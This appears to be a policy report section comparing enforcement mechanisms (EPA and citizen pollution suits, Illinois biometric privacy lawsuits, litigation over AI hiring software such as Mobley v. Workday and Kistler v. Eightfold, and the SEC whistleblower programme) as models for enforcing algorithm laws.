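The EPA and its critics give very different accounts of recent enforcement. In its *FY25 Annual Report Enforcement and Compliance* (2026), the EPA reports nearly 8,300 inspections in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the second-highest number in eight years, and 2,127 completed civil cases, the most in nine years. It also reports more than $650 million in civil penalties.

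The Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group, counted new lawsuits instead. Its report *Declining Environmental Enforcement in Trump's Second Term* (2026) found that the Justice Department filed 16 civil suits against polluters in the first year of that term, compared with 67 in the first year of Biden's term, 86 in that of Trump's first term and 127 in that of Obama's second.

Both sets of numbers can be right, because the EPA settles most cases without going to court. The Environmental Integrity Project found that these administrative settlements rose by 35% compared with the same months under Biden, but nearly 40% of them were for violations involving risk-management plans or drinking water systems. Only half of the settlements included a penalty, compared with 59% under Biden. Completed cases also partly reflect earlier work. EDGI, which tracks federal environmental data, found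 that 87% of the air pollution cases closed in 2025 had begun before Trump took office.

New lawsuits are therefore the better measure of what polluters can expect from now on, though one year's filings are a small sample. Inside Climate News' *The Trump EPA Is a Toothless Friend of Polluting Industries, Analysis Shows* traces the long decline in civil suits back to the 2010 midterm elections.

Many violations go unresolved for years. In January 2026, the EPA listed 3,001 facilities as having been in "significant noncompliance" with the Clean Water Act for at least three years. The Environmental Integrity Project reports that over the previous year, federal and state agencies took enforcement action against 2% of facilities with water violations and 12% of those with air violations. These violations come from the EPA's own database, so poor information doesn't explain the lack of enforcement.

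In a December 2025 memo, the EPA told staff to put "compliance assistance" (advice and training) ahead of enforcement. It also required them to get a political appointee's approval before ordering most kinds of outside audit of a violator. Advice is a sensible base for an enforcement pyramid, but firms have less reason to follow it if they see few lawsuits or penalties. State agencies may limit the harm, since they do much of the enforcement and imposed 22 of the 24 fines in Shimshack and Ward's study.

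### How citizens use the discharge reports

Congress expected agencies to sometimes fail to act. The Clean Water Act, the Clean Air Act and several other federal laws let private individuals and groups sue a polluter directly, or sue the EPA for neglecting a mandatory duty. According to SEJ's *Trump DOJ Bids To Block Public From Suing To Enforce Environmental Laws* (2026), people have used these provisions in more than 2,000 lawsuits since the 1970s. That averages about 40 a year, more than twice the number of civil suits the Justice Department filed in the year to January 2026.

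Water cases are unusually cheap to prepare because the monthly discharge reports are public. A local group can compare the limits in a plant's permit with the figures the plant has filed, and list every month in which the plant exceeded a limit. For example, a plant whose permit allows an average of 30 milligrams of solids per litre might have reported 42 in March. Courts generally treat such a report as an admission, so the group doesn't need to enter the plant or take samples.

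The maximum penalty is more than $60,000 a day for each violation. Some courts have counted a breach of a monthly average limit as a violation on every day of that month, which would put the maximum for a 31-day month above $1.8 million. Judges usually impose far less than the maximum.

Penalties from citizen suits go to the US Treasury, so the plaintiffs have less to gain from weak cases than plaintiffs who collect damages for themselves. They can still get a court order to stop the pollution, and the court can make the polluter pay their legal fees, which allows environmental groups to afford strong cases.

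In the deterrence model, public reports raise L, the legal risk a firm takes on by disclosing. New York employers can respond to that risk by keeping a bad audit off their websites. A plant with a pollution permit can't do this, because the regulator knows it must file a report every month. A missing report is a violation that anyone can see, and a false one is a crime.

Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed giving public interest groups the same information and right to sue as the regulator, because they worried that a regulator which negotiates with the same firms for years might grow too close to them.

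### What limits citizen suits

Before suing, a group must give 60 days' notice to the polluter, the EPA and the state. During that time, regulators can take over the case or the plant can fix the problem. In *Gwaltney v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987), the Supreme Court ruled that citizens can't sue under the Clean Water Act over wholly past violations. A plant that stops polluting within the 60 days, with no prospect of a repeat, may therefore avoid a citizen suit. The river benefits when the plant stops polluting, but the rule also lets a plant put off spending money on compliance until it gets a notice.

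A group also needs standing, meaning at least one of its members has suffered a concrete injury that the court could remedy. It can't sue if the EPA or the state is already "diligently prosecuting" the same violation in court. An administrative penalty case can also block a claim for penalties if the agency started it before the citizens gave notice. A weak settlement with an agency can therefore protect a polluter from a stronger citizen suit.

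*Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2000, shows how these limits work. In 1992, Friends of the Earth gave notice that it would sue Laidlaw, whose treatment plant in South Carolina had repeatedly discharged too much mercury into a river. Laidlaw's lawyer asked the state to sue the company first, then drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee. The state settled for $100,000 on the last day before the group could go to court. The trial judge held that this was not diligent prosecution, allowed the group's case to proceed and eventually imposed a penalty of $405,800.

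Laidlaw argued that nobody had standing to sue, because the judge had found no proof of harm to the environment. The Supreme Court disagreed, ruling that neighbours had suffered sufficient injury because their reasonable concern about the discharges had stopped them from fishing and swimming in the river.

Citizen suits now face a more basic challenge. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, has sued the AI company xAI under the Clean Air Act. In June 2026 the Justice Department filed in support of xAI and asserted that the federal government can stop such suits (Wittenberg, 2026, *Trump DOJ wants to sideline citizens in pollution fights*). It argues that the Constitution gives the executive branch exclusive discretion over when to enforce environmental laws (Jones, 2026, *Citizen Suits Face New Legal Pressure in Court*). No court had accepted this argument by 20 August. In a Tennessee sewage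 case, the Pacific Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, is also trying to bar outside groups from suing over water pollution (Willson, 2026, *Tennessee sewage case could reshape who polices polluters*).

If the courts agreed, people could no longer use citizen suits to enforce the law when an administration chose not to, which is when the suits matter most. The argument concerns the federal executive's powers, so it wouldn't directly affect suits under state or city laws, including most current US laws on algorithms.

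### Using these tools for algorithm laws

Water permits create a list of who has to report. New York's hiring law has no such list, but the register of audits that Gerchick and colleagues proposed would supply one. If audits were also due by a fixed date each year, anyone could spot a late filing.

Employers that never registered would remain hard to find. Registration would work better for laws on the largest AI developers, because those developers are few and well known.

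Standing could be a further obstacle. A swimmer can explain how a polluted river affects them, but someone who complains only that an employer published no audit may struggle in federal court, which generally requires some harm beyond the missing document. A rejected job applicant has a better claim to standing, and state courts can apply looser rules.

Escalation would require less new legislation. DCWP could put every employer it catches without an audit on a watched list and check those employers each year. But Harrington's scheme works only if the regulator also inspects some firms in the ordinary group. In the example above, cutting that group's inspection rate from 10% to 1% would leave only about 9% of firms in the watched group and reduce compliance from 50% to 9%. With no inspections of the ordinary group, which is close to New York's practice until 2025, the watched group would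 stay empty.

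## Private lawsuits over algorithms: Illinois's biometric law and hiring software

Illinois regulates fingerprint and face scans but assigns no agency to enforce the rules. If a company collects a person's data unlawfully, that person can sue it for a fixed sum. These suits have cost companies hundreds of millions of dollars. Plaintiffs' lawyers are now trying to hold the makers of hiring software liable under older discrimination and credit-reporting laws, which also let individuals sue.

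### What the Illinois law requires

Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) covers fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans, and scans of hand or face geometry. Before collecting any of these, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a policy on when it will destroy the data. The Act exempts government bodies, their contractors, many financial institutions, and data that health care providers collect from patients.

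These duties are easy to meet. An employer can make signing a release a condition of the job, and an electronic signature is enough. A worker who dislikes the fingerprint scanner may therefore have no real choice, even if the employer complies fully.

Anyone "aggrieved by a violation" of Illinois's biometric law can sue. The court can award $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the actual loss if that is larger, plus legal fees. The fixed amounts matter because workers can rarely prove that a missing consent form caused them a loss.

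### How violations add up

Few people sued under the law before 2015. As suits became more common, companies argued that nobody was "aggrieved" by missing paperwork alone. The Illinois Supreme Court rejected this in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019). The amusement park had taken a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for a season pass without his mother's written consent. The court ruled that he could sue without showing further harm. It reasoned that private suits were the Act's only means of enforcement, and that companies had the strongest incentive to comply if they were liable before anything went wrong.

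*Cothron v. White Castle* (2023) decided how to count violations. Employees of the hamburger chain scanned a finger to open their pay stubs and work computers, and a manager sued because the company had not asked for her consent until 2018. By four votes to three, the court held that every scan was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 workers. The majority replied that trial judges could award less and suggested that the legislature make its intentions clearer.

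Illinois amended the law in August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same person's data by the same method now commits a single violation, and the person can recover at most once. A similar rule covers repeated disclosure to the same recipient.

Suppose an employer never gets consent from its 500 workers, and each worker scans a finger four times a day, 250 days a year. Under *Tims v. Black Horse Carriers*, another 2023 ruling, people have five years to sue, so the claim could cover 500 × 4 × 250 × 5 = 2.5 million scans.

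| Type of violation | Maximum when every scan counts | Maximum under the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent ($1,000) | $2.5 billion | $500,000 |
| Intentional or reckless ($5,000) | $12.5 billion | $2.5 million |

If the employer also sent the fingerprints to a payroll company without consent, the workers could claim another $500,000 for negligence. Trial judges at first disagreed about whether the amendment applied to suits already under way.

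In this example the amendment cuts the maximum by a factor of 5,000, but the employer still has good reason to comply. If forms and a policy cost $5,000, they are worth buying when the chance of a successful suit is above 1%. For an employer with ten workers, the maximum is $10,000, so the chance would have to be above 50%. The law now puts much less pressure on small businesses, and lawyers have less reason to sue them.

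Legislators have proposed other limits. *HB2252*, a 2023 Illinois bill, would have required 30 days' written notice before a suit, similar to the notice required for citizen suits over pollution. A more recent Illinois bill would let companies show their retention policy only to the people whose data they collect, which would make the policy harder for outsiders to check. The Act currently contains neither change.

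### What the lawsuits achieved

Published counts, mostly from law firms and business groups, run to well over a thousand suits. In most, workers sued over fingerprint time clocks. Recording Law's *Illinois Biometric Privacy Laws* (2026), an anonymous guide, puts the settlements at "billions of dollars", which is plausible but hard to confirm. Four of the best-known settlements, with Facebook ($650 million), Google ($100 million), TikTok ($92 million) and the railway BNSF ($75 million), total $917 million, though TikTok's also covered people and claims outside Illinois.

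Companies have paid far less than the theoretical maximum. In 2022, the jury in the first biometric case to go to trial found that BNSF had violated the law 45,600 times, once for each truck driver in the class. The judge entered a judgment of $228 million, then threw out the amount because damages under the Act are discretionary. BNSF later settled for $75 million, about $1,600 per driver before legal fees. White Castle settled for about $9.4 million, or roughly $1,000 per worker. That is about what a company would owe for one negligent violation per person, so the amendment may have changed what companies could owe more than what they typically pay.

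In the Facebook case, the judge gave the lawyers $97.5 million, or 15% of the fund, and more than a million users received about $397 each. Most people in the class got nothing because they never filed a claim. In smaller cases, lawyers often receive about a third of the fund.

The suits also seem to have changed what companies do. Facebook shut down its face recognition system in November 2021, several months after a court approved the settlement, and said it would delete more than a billion people's face templates. It cited wider public concerns and uncertain regulation, so the lawsuit was probably one reason among several. Clearview AI, which built a face search engine from photos on the internet, settled a suit by the American Civil Liberties Union in 2022. It agreed to stop selling access to its face database to most private companies nationwide, and to any Illinois government body for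 five years.

Other companies kept products out of the state. Sony didn't sell its robot dog Aibo in Illinois because the dog recognises faces. Google withheld an app feature that matched users' selfies with museum portraits. Withdrawing a harmful product counts as a success, but people in Illinois may have lost products they would have agreed to use.

There is much less evidence about ordinary employers. Many have presumably started using consent forms because a form costs far less than a lawsuit, but settlement totals can't show how many. A large total could mean either that the law works or that companies keep breaking it.

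### States where only the attorney general can sue

Texas has had a similar biometric law since 2009, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation, five times the highest fixed sum in Illinois. The attorney general brought no major case until 2022, when Texas sued Meta, Facebook's parent company. Meta settled in 2024 for $1.4 billion, and Google agreed in 2025 to pay $1.375 billion over biometric and other privacy claims. Washington's attorney general has been able to enforce a biometric law since 2017 but has reached no comparable settlement under it.

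For its first 13 years, then, the Texas law combined a large penalty (F in the deterrence model) with a probability of detection (p) that looked close to zero. Companies may have revised their estimate of p since the Meta case, but an attorney general with limited staff will still choose large targets. A restaurant that scans its workers' fingers faces much more legal risk in Illinois, where any of those workers can sue.

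Private suits don't explain every withdrawal, because Google also withheld its portrait feature in Texas. A large enough penalty can worry a cautious company even if the state has never imposed it. Settlement money in Texas goes to the state, while in Illinois it goes to lawyers and the people who file claims.

### Why the Illinois model is hard to copy for hiring

Chien and colleagues searched for US enforcement actions over algorithmic discrimination up to May 2025 and found 15, counting suits, settlements and complaints to regulators in every field from hiring to parole. There have been more than a thousand biometric suits, which is a large difference even though the search was selective.

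Workers know that a machine has scanned their finger and usually know whether they signed a consent form, so a lawyer can establish most of the case in one phone call. Rejected job applicants often don't know that software scored their application or how other applicants fared. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report, cites experts who attribute the scarcity of lawsuits over hiring software partly to this lack of knowledge and partly to the technology's complexity.

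Applicants occasionally discover by accident that hiring software discriminated against them. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) sued the tutoring company iTutorGroup over software that rejected women over 55 and men over 60. An applicant had applied twice with different birth dates and received an interview only with the more recent birth date. Comparing two applications this way can reveal a fixed age cut-off, but it would rarely expose a model that slightly lowers the scores of older applicants.

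Discrimination law also doesn't set fixed damages, as the Illinois law does. In most hiring suits, plaintiffs have to show what they lost, which depends on whether they would have got the job without the software.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through hiring software made by Workday, and every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability. Other applicants have since joined the suit.

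The main claims rest on disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even unintentionally. An employer can defend the practice by showing that it serves a legitimate need of the job or business, though the exact test depends on the law.

Workday argued that it only supplies software. In July 2024, however, Judge Rita Lin let the claim proceed that Workday was an agent of the employers, because they had allegedly handed it part of the job of rejecting applicants. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, the decision depended heavily on how automated the software was and how much authority it had. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) adds that the judge wanted to avoid a loophole in liability. New York's hiring audit law has that loophole because it places no duties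 on vendors.

One weakness of the agency theory is that a vendor can argue that its software only advises and that a recruiter decides. Workday told Reuters that its tools make no hiring decisions and look only at job qualifications. A New York employer can similarly avoid the audit law by giving the software's score less weight.

The later rulings have mostly favoured the plaintiffs:

- In May 2025, Judge Lin let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action. In this kind of case people must actively join, and Wiggins Childs Pantazis Fisher & Goldfarb's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a notice from the plaintiffs' lawyers, gave applicants aged 40 and over until 7 March 2026.
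- On 6 March 2026, she rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law protects only employees, not applicants, from disparate impact.
- On 22 June 2026, she held that California's discrimination law could cover applicants and jobs elsewhere, because Workday allegedly runs its screening from California. She also let a plaintiff who had survived cancer argue that the software treats gaps in employment as a sign of illness.

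In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* (2026), the employment lawyer Heather Bussing plays down the March ruling because courts and agencies had long accepted such age claims. But HR Dive reports that the federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have rejected them. An appeal could therefore end the largest part of the case.

Workday has succeeded in narrowing the case. In June the judge dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants that the plaintiffs had added without permission. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2026) reports that she also struck allegations about Workday's hiring of its own staff. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) reports that the parties were still exchanging evidence in about September 2026. More than three years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the software discriminates.

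### Kistler v. Eightfold

Two job applicants in California, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued the hiring software company Eightfold in January 2026. They argue that its applicant scores are consumer reports, like credit reports or background checks, and that Eightfold ignored the rules for such reports. This claim doesn't require them to prove that the software is biased.

According to the complaint in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI Inc* (2026), Eightfold's software gives each applicant a score from 0 to 5 for "likelihood of success". It allegedly draws on social media profiles, location data and internet activity as well as the application, and employers often look only at people with high scores.

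The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 defines a consumer report broadly. It includes information from a consumer reporting agency about a person's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life, if an employer uses it or expects to use it in deciding whether to hire that person. A consumer reporting agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates such information to supply reports to others, which the plaintiffs say Eightfold does.

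MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports that Eightfold replied in its motion to dismiss that employers use its software internally to analyse information that applicants provide. In July, according to MLex, the company added that it neither compiles dossiers from outside sources nor sells reports. The dispute is partly factual. Eightfold looks more like a supplier of office software if its score uses only the résumé and the employer's own records, but much more like a background check company if the score also uses profiles collected elsewhere.

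In 2024, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance that took a view close to the plaintiffs'. FindLaw reports that the Trump administration withdrew the guidance in May 2025. The statute has not changed, so the court must interpret it for itself. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on Eightfold's motion on 4 August 2026, and Epstein Becker Green reported no ruling as of about September.

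The National Law Review puts damages at $100 to $1,000 per willful violation, so a class of one million applicants could claim between $100 million and $1 billion. But the Supreme Court held in *Safeco v. Burr* (2007) that a company that misreads the Act does not violate it willfully if its reading was reasonable. Eightfold could lose the argument about what the Act covers and still avoid these damages, because no court had clearly applied the Act to such scores before.

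Even so, a ruling for the plaintiffs could help applicants beyond the money. An employer that plans to reject someone because of a consumer report must first give them a copy, and they can dispute errors in it. Applicants would therefore learn about a score before an employer rejected them because of it. New York's general notice on a careers page doesn't tell them that a score counted against them. Connecticut will require more from October 2027, when employers must give written notice that includes the software's trade name. A lawyer who hears from several rejected applicants could then see that employers had used the same product on all of them.

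### What discovery can reveal

In discovery, the stage before trial, each side can demand documents and data from the other and question witnesses under oath. A New York audit gives selection or scoring rates by sex and race, often pooled across employers. It does not cover age or disability, two of the main issues in *Mobley*. Discovery could also show which data affect a score, what cut-offs employers chose, whether results differ between jobs, and what the vendor's staff knew about any problems.

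The Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025) shows how much a vendor can still withhold. The plaintiffs asked for data showing which demographic groups the people in Workday's bias evaluations belonged to. Workday answered that none existed, and the court accepted this. If nobody recorded applicants' race or age, the plaintiffs will have to find that information elsewhere.

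In May 2026 a magistrate judge, Laurel Beeler, refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) explains that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. The law firm Houston Harbaugh reports that the privilege also covered the testing code and the results.

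A lawyer's study of facts doesn't make those facts secret. Epstein Becker Green notes that plaintiffs can still obtain the underlying facts about how the tools perform, and PYMNTS, summarising a third firm's article, reports that Workday had to produce the historical data behind its bias audits. These accounts suggest that the plaintiffs may get raw records but will have to redo the analysis themselves.

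Beeler also ruled that Workday need not produce its customers' applicant data. CDF Labor Law (2026) explains that under Workday's contracts each customer owns its data, so Workday doesn't control it in the legal sense. Workday has more than 11,500 clients, and the plaintiffs may have to seek the records from each employer separately.

The privilege ruling gives companies a reason to test for bias through their lawyers and keep the results private. A law that requires publication limits this, because a company can't claim that a published audit is confidential. A published audit can also give applicants the evidence they need to start a suit, and discovery can then reveal what the audit left out.

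### Objections to private suits

Businesses object that they face statutory damages for trivial mistakes. Six Flags had taken one boy's thumbprint for a season pass, and White Castle's workers had used a fingerprint scanner for years without any known leak. The Illinois legislature reasoned that a stolen fingerprint, unlike a stolen card number, can't be replaced, so the law should apply before any harm occurs. This argument is good for biometric data but weaker for a missing hiring notice, although a notice that arrives after the hiring decision is also of little use.

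The second objection is that companies settle weak claims because they can't risk losing. A 5% chance of losing $2.5 billion has an expected cost of $125 million, so a company might pay tens of millions to settle a case it would probably win. The same chance of losing $500,000 has an expected cost of $25,000, which is less than the legal fees for a trial. Counting one violation per person therefore removes most of the pressure to settle from the damages alone. A legislature could go further by capping total damages for small firms or allowing a short period to fix a first mistake, though firms that expect such a period have less reason to comply before someone complains.

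Standing, the concrete-injury rule that also limits citizen suits, is a bigger obstacle for disclosure laws. In *Bryant v. Compass Group* (2020), the Seventh Circuit applied the rule to a worker's suit over a vending machine that scanned fingerprints. It held that she could sue in federal court over the company's failure to get her informed consent, but not over its failure to publish a retention policy, which was a duty owed to the public in general. A missing bias audit looks much more like the missing retention policy.

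The Supreme Court set a similar limit for credit reports in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals, but only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to a business could sue over the false alerts. The Eightfold plaintiffs are better placed than the rest of that group because they allege that the scores went to employers.

Littler's *California Courts of Appeal Split* reports that more credit-reporting suits have started or stayed in state court since a 2016 Supreme Court ruling on standing, but California's appeal courts disagree about whether state rules also require a concrete injury. Kistler and Bhaumik sued Eightfold in state court, and Eightfold moved the case to federal court.

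Arbitration clauses may block more cases than standing does. In *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld contracts that make employees bring claims one at a time before a private arbitrator. An individual claim over a missing notice is rarely worth a lawyer's time, and arbitration usually keeps the evidence private. Lawyers have responded by filing thousands of individual claims at once, so that the company owes arbitration fees on each. About 35,000 Samsung users tried this under the Illinois law, but in 2024 the Seventh Circuit overturned an order requiring Samsung to pay its share of the fees.

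These objections support careful drafting more than they support leaving enforcement to an agency alone. A hiring law could give each applicant one modest fixed payment for a missing notice and let state courts hear the claims. It could do less about arbitration, because federal law generally overrides state limits on arbitration clauses. It would also need to define clearly which software it covers. Under New York's current definition, private plaintiffs would still have to prove how much weight a recruiter gave to a score, although they could seek that evidence in discovery.

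### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In 2024 the EEOC filed a brief supporting Derek Mobley against Workday's motion to dismiss his amended complaint. The agency has since deleted the guidance it cited in the brief, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close pending charges based only on that theory. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, the Justice Department argued in a June 2026 memo that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines conflict with Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination.

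Hiring software is more exposed to this change than most employment practices. A model may learn to favour traits that are less common among older or Black applicants, though vendors rarely program a model to reject those applicants outright. Disparate impact is the legal theory that fits this kind of learned bias. Federal agencies can still pursue deliberate rules like iTutorGroup's age limits, but such rules are probably less common than learned bias.

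The President can't repeal the disparate impact theory by himself, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. Individuals can still sue once they have filed a charge with the EEOC and received its letter permitting them to sue. The Justice Department's memo doesn't bind courts either. Mills reports that attorneys general from 14 states responded in September 2026 with joint guidance that the theory remains valid under federal and state law. Texas's AI law, however, in force since January 2026, bans only intentional discrimination.

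Private suits now account for much more of the enforcement, but they can't fully replace the EEOC. The agency can investigate an employer without first persuading a judge that the claim is plausible, and it doesn't need a case to pay for itself. Nor do the arbitration clauses that applicants sign bind the agency, under the Supreme Court's ruling in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002). If an applicant has signed such a clause and state officials don't pursue disparate impact, there may now be nobody who can take the case to court.

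## Rewards for insiders: the US securities whistleblower programme

The people who buy, build or run hiring software know things about it that rejected applicants don't, but they can lose their jobs for reporting their employer. Since 2011, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, has tried to offset that risk by paying whistleblowers a share of the penalties that result from their tips.

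### How the programme works

Congress created the programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis. A successful case has five steps:

1. Someone voluntarily gives the SEC original information, which must come from their own knowledge or analysis. A person who speaks up only after investigators have asked about the subject doesn't qualify.
2. The SEC investigates and brings a case that ends in sanctions of more than $1 million.
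3. The SEC posts a notice of the case on its website, and the whistleblower has 90 days to claim an award.
4. The SEC decides whether the tip helped and sets an award of 10% to 30% of the money it collects. If several people helped, they share that amount.
5. A special fund pays the award. The fund's money comes from sanctions on violators, not from taxpayers.

The percentage applies only to the money collected, which may be less than the amount ordered. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who explained complicated transactions, identified witnesses and saved the staff a lot of time. The SEC paid the whistleblower nothing because it had not collected any money from the violator when it decided the claim.

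The percentage is higher for whistleblowers who provide important information and continued help, and lower for those who wait too long to report or took part in the misconduct. Under rules in force since December 2020, the SEC presumes that a whistleblower should get the full 30% if that would be no more than $5 million and nothing counts against them. The February 2026 report describes these rules and mentions no later change.

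The SEC generally has to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential. Phillips & Cohen, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, lists this as one of the programme's three attractions, along with money and job protection. Whistleblowers who submit a tip through a lawyer can stay anonymous until the SEC is ready to pay them. If an employer retaliates, the whistleblower can sue for reinstatement and double back pay. Companies are also not allowed to use contracts to stop people from contacting the SEC. According to the law firm Troutman (2025), the SEC has brought many cases over such contracts even when they had not stopped anyone.

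### Recent tips and awards

The SEC's fiscal year ends in September. The table combines its 2025 report with accounts of the 2024 report by the National Law Review, Phillips & Cohen and the law firm Carlton Fields, in *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tips received | about 25,000 | about 27,000 |
| Tips from the same two people | about 14,000 | about 12,000 |
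| Tips from everyone else | about 11,000 | about 15,000 |
| Total awards | $255 million | $60 million |
| People who received awards | 47 | 48 |
| Average award | $5.4 million | $1.25 million |

One year's total is a poor measure of the programme's health, because a few large cases dominate it. In 2024, two people split about $98 million. But the SEC has also been enforcing less. It filed 456 cases in fiscal 2025, nearly 22% fewer than the year before, according to Financial Planning's *SEC finds little to celebrate in record $18B penalty haul*. Outten & Golden (2026), another whistleblower law firm, reports that the agency lost 17% of its staff that year and estimates that $218 million to $655 million in awards is still pending. Awards usually come years after the tip, so the drop in cases will probably reduce awards in later years.

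The SEC denied all 24 claims that it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, from October to December 2025, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Wang (2026) reported for the same advocacy site that by August, total payouts were slightly ahead of 2025, but the average award had fallen to a historic low. In fiscal 2025, before these changes, tips from people other than the two prolific filers had risen by more than a third.

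### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, before the SEC programme existed. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed it. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, the media 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Employees' true share may be higher, because some could have secretly tipped off the journalists or regulators who got the credit.

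Money seems to have made employees much more likely to expose fraud. The federal False Claims Act of 1863 lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. These suits are especially common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds in the sample and 14% of the frauds in other industries. Healthcare workers might also speak up more because they see patients harmed, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences between industries.

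The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned retaliation against employees who report fraud at listed companies, but did not reward them for reporting it. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that employees exposed more fraud after the law passed, though their data cover only about two years under it, too short a period to rule out a modest effect.

Outside auditors had their own reason to stay quiet, because those who exposed a client's fraud were more likely to lose the client than those who did not, and they gained no significant new business in return. A bias auditor in New York who reported a client to DCWP could expect a similar outcome.

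### Whether rewards bring in better cases

Court rulings provided a good test of larger rewards. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) uses more than 5,000 False Claims Act suits filed between 1994 and 2012. During those years, three federal appeals courts issued rulings that raised what a whistleblower could expect to earn. Each ruling bound only the lower courts in its region, so the paper could compare those courts with the rest of the country before and after each ruling.

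Whistleblowers filed 6.9% more suits where the rewards had grown. The Justice Department investigated the average suit for 36.5% longer and joined 3.2% more of the suits, and 3% more ended in a settlement. If the extra money had mainly attracted people with weak claims, the government should have joined a smaller share of the suits, and a smaller share should have settled.

Insiders also seem to make cases stronger. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) found higher penalties and longer prison sentences in cases that involved a whistleblower. In an earlier version, penalties were 30% higher and prison sentences nearly twice as long, according to Compliance Week. But whistleblowers may simply be more likely to report the worst frauds. The researchers adjusted for the number and type of violations, but that can't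 capture everything that makes one fraud worse than another. Their data also come from before the SEC paid large bounties, so they are not evidence that paying insiders helps.

### Whether rewards deter fraud

The SEC programme began for every listed company at almost the same time, which leaves no obvious comparison group. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, used differences in state law to create one. Some states already paid for tips about accounting fraud at companies in which their pension funds had invested, so managers at those companies had faced the risk of a paid informant for years. Managers elsewhere first faced it when the SEC programme started.

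Berger and Lee compared how the two groups changed, using a sample of more than 6,700 companies, according to Radical Compliance, a blog on corporate compliance. The programme reduced the likelihood of fraud by 12% to 22%, depending on the method, without a significant rise in audit fees, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where Berger works. For illustration, if 5% of companies would otherwise have committed fraud, the programme would have reduced that to between 3.9% and 4.4%. The true effect could be somewhat larger, because the SEC's rewards also made fraud riskier for the comparison companies. But researchers can't observe undetected fraud, so any such estimate depends on how well their measure tracks it.

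*Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023) estimated the deterrent effect of several successful False Claims Act suits over Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. Settlements of $1.9 billion led to savings of nearly $19 billion, about $10 for every dollar recovered, as other providers stopped billing in the same way. The average suit probably saves much less, since these were case studies of successful suits.

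Bounties may raise the probability of detection more cheaply than inspections do, because managers can't tell which of their employees might report them.

### What whistleblowers lose

Dey and colleagues also traced what happened to up to 1,168 whistleblowers. According to the whistleblowers' own court filings, employers fired more than a third of them, harassed about 16% and threatened about 10%. Only 21% reported no retaliation. In the smaller study by Dyck and colleagues, 82% of named employees said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their jobs change significantly, though Dey and colleagues note that this figure comes from 17 people.

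Whistleblowers appeared to lose less money than this treatment suggests. In the long term, their yearly income was up to 8.6%, or $6,500, lower than that of similar colleagues at the same company. Their expected reward was about $140,000, enough to cover that loss for 21 years.

There are two reasons to doubt that comparison. First, the researchers could not see anyone's pay, so they used the median income of the neighbourhood where each person lived. Someone who took a large pay cut but kept their house would appear to have lost no income. Second, $140,000 is an average over people who won very different amounts, including many who won nothing. An employee who can't afford to lose a salary may reasonably care more about the chance of getting nothing than about the average.

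### Objections to paying insiders

The SEC receives many weak tips, but two people account for much of the volume. The agency can permanently bar anyone who files three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five people in fiscal 2025. That power doesn't stop people from sending tips without claiming awards, so a small agency would also need a quick way to sort tips. DCWP receives so few complaints about hiring software that it is far from having this problem.

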